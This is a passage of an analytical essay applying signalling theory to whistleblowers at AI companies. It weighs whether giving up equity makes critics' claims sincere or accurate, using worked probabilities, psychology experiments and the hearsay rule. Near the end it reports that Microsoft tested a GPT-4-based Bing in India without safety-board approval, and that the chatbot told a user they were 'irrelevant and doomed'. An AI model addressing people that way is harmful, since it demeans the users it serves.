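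A signal can also become uninformative when everyone sends it. In another of Spence's examples, everyone gets the same education because employers would assume that anyone without it was less productive. If audiences ignored every critic who still owned shares, insincere critics with enough to gain would give theirs up too, and giving up shares would no longer be much evidence of sincerity.

### From sincerity to accuracy

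Spence noted that the cost of a signal may be linked to one ability and not another, so a diploma can be informative for some jobs and useless for others. Similarly, Ruth's payment can show that she believes what she says, but she may still have misread the test results or never seen them.

Suppose sincere insiders are right 70% of the time and insincere ones 20%, since someone who doesn't care about the truth will sometimes hit on it by accident. Before Ruth pays anything, an outsider thinks there is a 60% chance that she is sincere. The chance that her claim is accurate is:

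0.60 × 70% + 0.40 × 20% = 50%

Ruth then gives up her units. If 38% of sincere insiders would have done this and only 3% of insincere ones, the chance that she is sincere rises to 95%. The chance that she is right rises much less:

0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 20% = 67.5%

If she had given up ten times as much and removed all doubt about her sincerity, the probability that her claim is true would still be only 70%. An outsider who treats her sacrifice as proof has probably confused the 95% probability that she is sincere with the 67.5% probability that her claim is true.

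On the same assumptions, a critic who could have paid and didn't is still 49% likely to be sincere. Her claim is 44% likely to be accurate, only six points lower than before anyone knew whether she would pay, because most sincere people wouldn't pay either. So it would be a mistake to dismiss critics who kept their money.

To raise the chance that her claim is accurate above 70%, Ruth has to show that she was in a position to know. The table gives that chance for different levels of reliability among sincere insiders, with insincere insiders right 20% of the time in every case.

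| Chance that she is sincere | Sincere insiders right 50% of the time | Right 70% | Right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (before paying) | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| 95% (after paying) | 48.5% | 67.5% | 86.5% |
| 100% | 50% | 70% | 90% |

An engineer might belong in the last column if she ran the tests herself, and in the first if she only heard about them from others.

### Conviction and evidence

The 70% ceiling depends on the assumption that sincere people who pay are as reliable as sincere people who don't. They may be less reliable, because people who feel certain are more willing to pay even when their evidence is poor. If sincere insiders as a group are right 70% of the time but those who pay are right only half the time, learning that Ruth paid should lower the estimated chance that she is right from 50% to 48.5%.

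But good evidence also makes people certain. Someone who has read a buried test report has a better reason to risk her savings than a colleague who has heard a rumour. If the sincere insiders who pay are right 80% of the time, the chance that Ruth is right rises to 77%.

The second possibility seems more likely for a claim about an event the speaker saw. With forecasts, two well-informed people can look at the same evidence and reach very different conclusions, and the more alarmed one is more likely to give up money over it.

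In a June 2024 New York Times article, republished by the NZ Herald, Kokotajlo put the chance that AGI would arrive by 2027 at 50%, and the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. In an earlier job he had predicted that AGI would arrive in 2050, but he moved the date closer after seeing how fast AI was improving. His willingness to lose most of his wealth makes it hard to doubt that he believed these forecasts. But many of his colleagues had seen the same systems and stayed at OpenAI, and his sacrifice can't show whether he or they had judged the evidence better.

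Giving up money may also affect what a critic believes afterwards. In an experiment by the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills (1959), women who had to go through an embarrassing initiation to join a discussion group liked the group more than women who got in easily, although the discussion was dull. A researcher who has given up $2 million because she thinks a company is reckless might similarly find it painful to conclude later that the company was fairly careful. Kokotajlo kept his equity, so he should feel less of this pressure than someone who lost hers.

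### Gains that offset the price

Critics can gain fame, donations for a new organisation or a job with a competitor. If a rival offered Ruth $700,000 to join it and denounce her old company, she could give up her units, lie about the tests and still come out $100,000 ahead. Outsiders often learn from headlines how much a critic gave up, but they seldom learn what the critic expected to gain.

A witness's motives should be judged by what the witness expected when making the decision, even if fame came later. Kokotajlo expected little publicity, and offering to give up about $2 million would have been a foolish way to seek it. His later prominence is a reason to watch for new interests, but it is weak evidence about his motives in April 2024.

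Coxon's case is less clear. The first instalment of equity he missed may have been worth only about $50,000, and someone could be willing to give up that much for even a modest hope of an audience. He also gave up a well-paid job, so he lost much more in total, but he would have lost all of it even if he had left quietly. His departure is decent evidence that he no longer wanted to work at Anthropic, but weaker evidence for any particular claim in his post.

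### Critics who expect a catastrophe

Another objection is that people who expect AI to transform the world soon may not care much about money. One commenter on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* wished people would realise how useless money will be after the "singularity", the point at which AI becomes powerful enough to remake the world. The commenter argued that either everyone dies or everyone gets a utopia in which old wealth probably doesn't matter.

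Others disagreed because people still have to live through the years before the singularity, and could spend the money on AI safety work. One wanted to be rich after the singularity too, and offered a bet in which he would hand over one share in a stock-market fund up front and get three back six months after the world economy had grown tenfold, if humanity was still alive.

This effect could be large in Kokotajlo's case. He told the New York Times that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, a little less than TIME's figure. If he thought the money would be useless after a catastrophe, and ignored anything he could buy with it before then, his own estimate of a 70% chance of catastrophe would make the equity worth only $510,000 to him. Someone only pretending to be worried would still value it at the full $1.7 million.

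His refusal to sign is better evidence of sincerity because forfeiting equity is a smaller sacrifice for people who really believe the forecast, just as education was easier for the good workers among Spence's applicants. It isn't better evidence of accuracy, since how much a person discounts the equity depends on how alarmed she is and not on whether she is right to be. The same equity would be worth $170,000 to someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 90%. Refusing to sign is therefore easiest for the people with the most extreme forecasts.

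### Paying before there is anything to say

When Kokotajlo refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement, he didn't yet know what he wanted to say. This counts in his favour, because he can hardly have refused in order to tell a lie he hadn't thought of. But it also means he didn't risk his equity on any of his later claims. By June 2024 OpenAI had promised not to take away former employees' equity, so he could have made a false accusation that month without losing his under the old exit terms.

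He still risked a dispute over confidentiality, because his account of OpenAI's internal safety process drew on things he had learned at work, which his confidentiality duty still covered. That risk came from the particular things he said, so it is more relevant to their credibility than the $1.7 million, although outsiders can't put a figure on it.

Suppose Ruth forfeits $600,000 in equity in March by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement. In June she accuses her company of skipping tests, and in September she predicts that AI will cause mass unemployment. Journalists may mention the $600,000 in all three stories. Forfeiting it shows that she valued being free to speak, but that is hardly any evidence that her forecast is right.

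### Critics who keep their shares

Andrew Ho criticised AI companies as overvalued while holding about $700,000 of OpenAI equity. Doing so probably cost him very little, so it is a weak example of a costly signal. Even if his interview had somehow lowered OpenAI's valuation by a tenth of a percent, he would have lost about $700.

His shares matter more as a source of bias. People who own part of a company have a reason to think well of it, and they may do so sincerely. Suppose that 10% of employees who hold shares will say the company is overvalued if it is, and 2% will say so if it isn't. Among former employees who have sold their shares, the figures are 20% and 10%. The shareholders are then five times as likely to make the criticism if it is right as if it is wrong, and the former employees only twice as likely. The numbers are invented, but they show how speaking against one's interest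 can be evidence of accuracy as well as sincerity, because the critic has to overcome wishful thinking first.

Giving up equity makes a former employee's criticism more credible only if the shares are her main interest. Todor Markov's OpenAI equity gave him a reason to go easy on the company, but his job at Anthropic gave him a reason not to. Outsiders would need to know how large each incentive was.

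Beth Barnes was paid for the OpenAI shares she sold, so the sale was a weak signal of her sincerity, but it removed a reason to doubt her. Similarly, Coxon owned no shares in Anthropic, which makes it easier to believe his claim, in a post reported by Mills, that the fear of extinction among people building AI "is not a marketing stunt". He did still have his OpenAI equity.

Coxon may have been most persuasive when he conceded that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. A critic who only wanted to damage the company would probably have left that out.

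### How audiences react

Psychologists have tested whether people trust speakers who argue against their own interest. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) had people read an interview in which either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor argued for either stronger or weaker courts. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. A chapter on persuasion in Rozenberg Quarterly cites the experiment to show that people trust speakers who seem to have nothing to gain.

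David Combs and Peggy Keller (2010) ran three studies about politicians, whom people tend to distrust. Participants read or watched material in which a candidate either praised an opponent or did something more usual, such as attacking the opponent or praising himself. They rated the candidate who praised his opponent as more trustworthy and were more willing to consider voting for him, whatever his party.

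The audience did not find out in either experiment whether the speaker was right. The criminal's arguments were no better than the prosecutor's, and a candidate who praises an opponent may be a worse judge of policy than one who attacks him. The results show what makes people believe a speaker, but not whether that belief is justified.

They also suggest that people can fake the effect. Combs and Keller presented their finding partly as a way for politicians to build trust, and a politician gives up very little by praising an opponent. *Building trust in a counterinsurgency context* describes further experiments, conducted with the US Department of Defense in mind, that tested whether the same technique could help people win trust in other cultures. According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, marketing agencies pay writers to pose online as delighted customers and add typos on purpose,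 so that they seem to have no stake in the sale. An AI critic could similarly make a show of giving up equity that was worth little or that she was about to lose anyway.

Audiences may even prefer the wrong kind of sacrifice, one made without working out the cost. In The New Republic, researchers described online experiments in which strangers made economic decisions that affected each other. People who did something kind without first calculating the cost seemed more trustworthy than people who calculated, presumably because someone who calculates might sell out for enough money. Participants who wanted to look trustworthy also calculated less.

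By that standard, Coxon, who didn't wait two months for his first shares, looks better than Kokotajlo, who took legal advice before refusing to sign. But a habit of thinking carefully before acting surely makes someone's warnings more likely to be accurate.

### Statements against interest in court

American courts have a rule based on the same intuition. They normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it says. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception when the speaker is unavailable to testify and the statement was so damaging to her finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if she believed it was true.

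Like Ruth's payment, the rule addresses whether the speaker believes her claim, not whether it is true. Rule 602 separately requires a witness to have personal knowledge of what she describes. If a statement that exposes the speaker to criminal liability is offered in a criminal case, the judge can admit it under the exception only if other circumstances clearly show that it is trustworthy.

The Supreme Court narrowed the exception further in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). A man caught with cocaine in his car had confessed and named someone else as its owner. The court held that the exception covers only those parts of a confession that are themselves against the speaker's interest. Suppose Ruth admits that she signed off on a launch without reading the tests, and adds that her manager told her to. The admission damages her, but it doesn't make her claim about her manager any more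 believable, because that claim partly excuses her.

Newspaper readers aren't bound by the rules of evidence, but they can use this distinction. Coxon's loss of his Anthropic equity doesn't make every claim in his post equally credible.

### Checking the claim itself

Corroboration means independent evidence that a claim is true, such as a document or a second witness. Suppose an auditor who checks the company's test records finds support for 80% of accurate claims and mistakenly finds support for 10% of inaccurate ones.

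| | Before the check | Records support the claim | Records don't support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth paid nothing | 50% | 89% | 18% |
| Ruth gave up her units | 67.5% | 94% | 32% |

An auditor's check of the records is much stronger evidence about Ruth's claim than her giving up $600,000. If the records support her, the forfeited money raises the probability that she is right by only about five percentage points. If they don't, she is probably wrong even though she gave up the money. This calculation assumes that the auditor gets honest records, which is optimistic when the company keeps them. Records also can't settle whether a company is taking too great a risk.

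*Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2017) extends Spence's model to employers who also have some direct but imperfect information about applicants. Some people who hear Ruth's claim likewise have some direct information about it. Her sacrifice should matter most to the people least able to check what she says, such as newspaper readers, who have little else to go on. A regulator who can demand the test results has little need to know what she gave up.

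It would be better still if insiders didn't have to pay to speak out. Under the scheme Richter and Kusner propose, an auditor keeps a confidential count of the reports about each company since its last audit and tends to investigate the company with the most. Without a sacrifice to filter out insincere reports, a few people with a grudge could attract an audit by filing many of them, but the auditor can then find out whether the reports are true.

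Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 OpenAI staff who had worked on AGI safety, only about 16 were left. That was fairly easy to check. His explanation, that people were "sort of individually giving up", would be harder to confirm, because a journalist would have to ask each person who left why they did.

### The Bing test in India

The best test of Kokotajlo's credibility is a claim he made to the New York Times in June 2024. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board" that was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. In 2022, Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

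Kokotajlo said he had heard that Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval. He added that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed this, saying the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it.

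A reader in 2024 therefore had to choose between Kokotajlo, who had risked $1.7 million, and Shaw, a spokesperson whose job was to defend his employer. Both could have been sincere, since Shaw may have had bad information. Kokotajlo was also repeating what someone else had told him, so under Rule 602 he probably couldn't have testified that the board hadn't approved the test. His sacrifice was no evidence of his source's honesty or knowledge, which made it a weaker reason to side with him than it may have seemed.

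There was already some public evidence. On 23 November 2022 Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot named Sydney, which had called a user "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) couldn't authenticate the replies, but found that they resembled what other people saw after the new Bing's public launch in February 2023. Microsoft confirmed that month that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing.

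Gupta gave up nothing to post her complaint, and she wrote it a year and a half before Kokotajlo spoke to the newspaper, so his account can't have influenced her. Her post supported his claim that the chatbot had behaved strangely in India, but it couldn't show which model Microsoft was using or whether the board had approved it.

Microsoft's public statements about its safety process didn't settle this either. Semafor quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as saying that researchers, policy experts and engineers had joined forces to study the new chatbot's potential harms. In an account of its safety practices, Microsoft also wrote that it had set up the joint board's procedures in 2021 and used them to review GPT-4. Microsoft could have reviewed the model before the main launch and still have tested it on the public before that review. But if the procedures dated from 2021, Microsoft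 can't easily argue that it had nobody to consult in 2022.

Microsoft later changed its answer. Madhyamam Online reported that after a New Yorker investigation, the company confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. According to the same report, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* also cites a confirmation of the story.

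| What Kokotajlo said or passed on | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| The version of Bing tested in India used GPT-4 | Microsoft denied it, then confirmed it |
| The safety board had not approved the test | The New Yorker's investigation supports it |
| The chatbot behaved strangely | Gupta's complaint of November 2022 supports it |
| The board learned of the test and did nothing | One former colleague's remark partly supports it |

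Jacob Hilton said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored". His remark fits Kokotajlo's account but doesn't establish what the safety board knew or when.

Madhyamam Online also reported that OpenAI's leadership didn't know of the test at the time, and that Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman hadn't mentioned it. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against the test, unless the advice came from people below the leadership.

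Kokotajlo was right about the part that Microsoft had denied most firmly. Microsoft's reversal is the best evidence for it, because the company had the records and embarrassed itself by contradicting its own spokesperson. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose his equity was useful mainly before the reversal, because it gave journalists a reason to keep asking after the company's denial.
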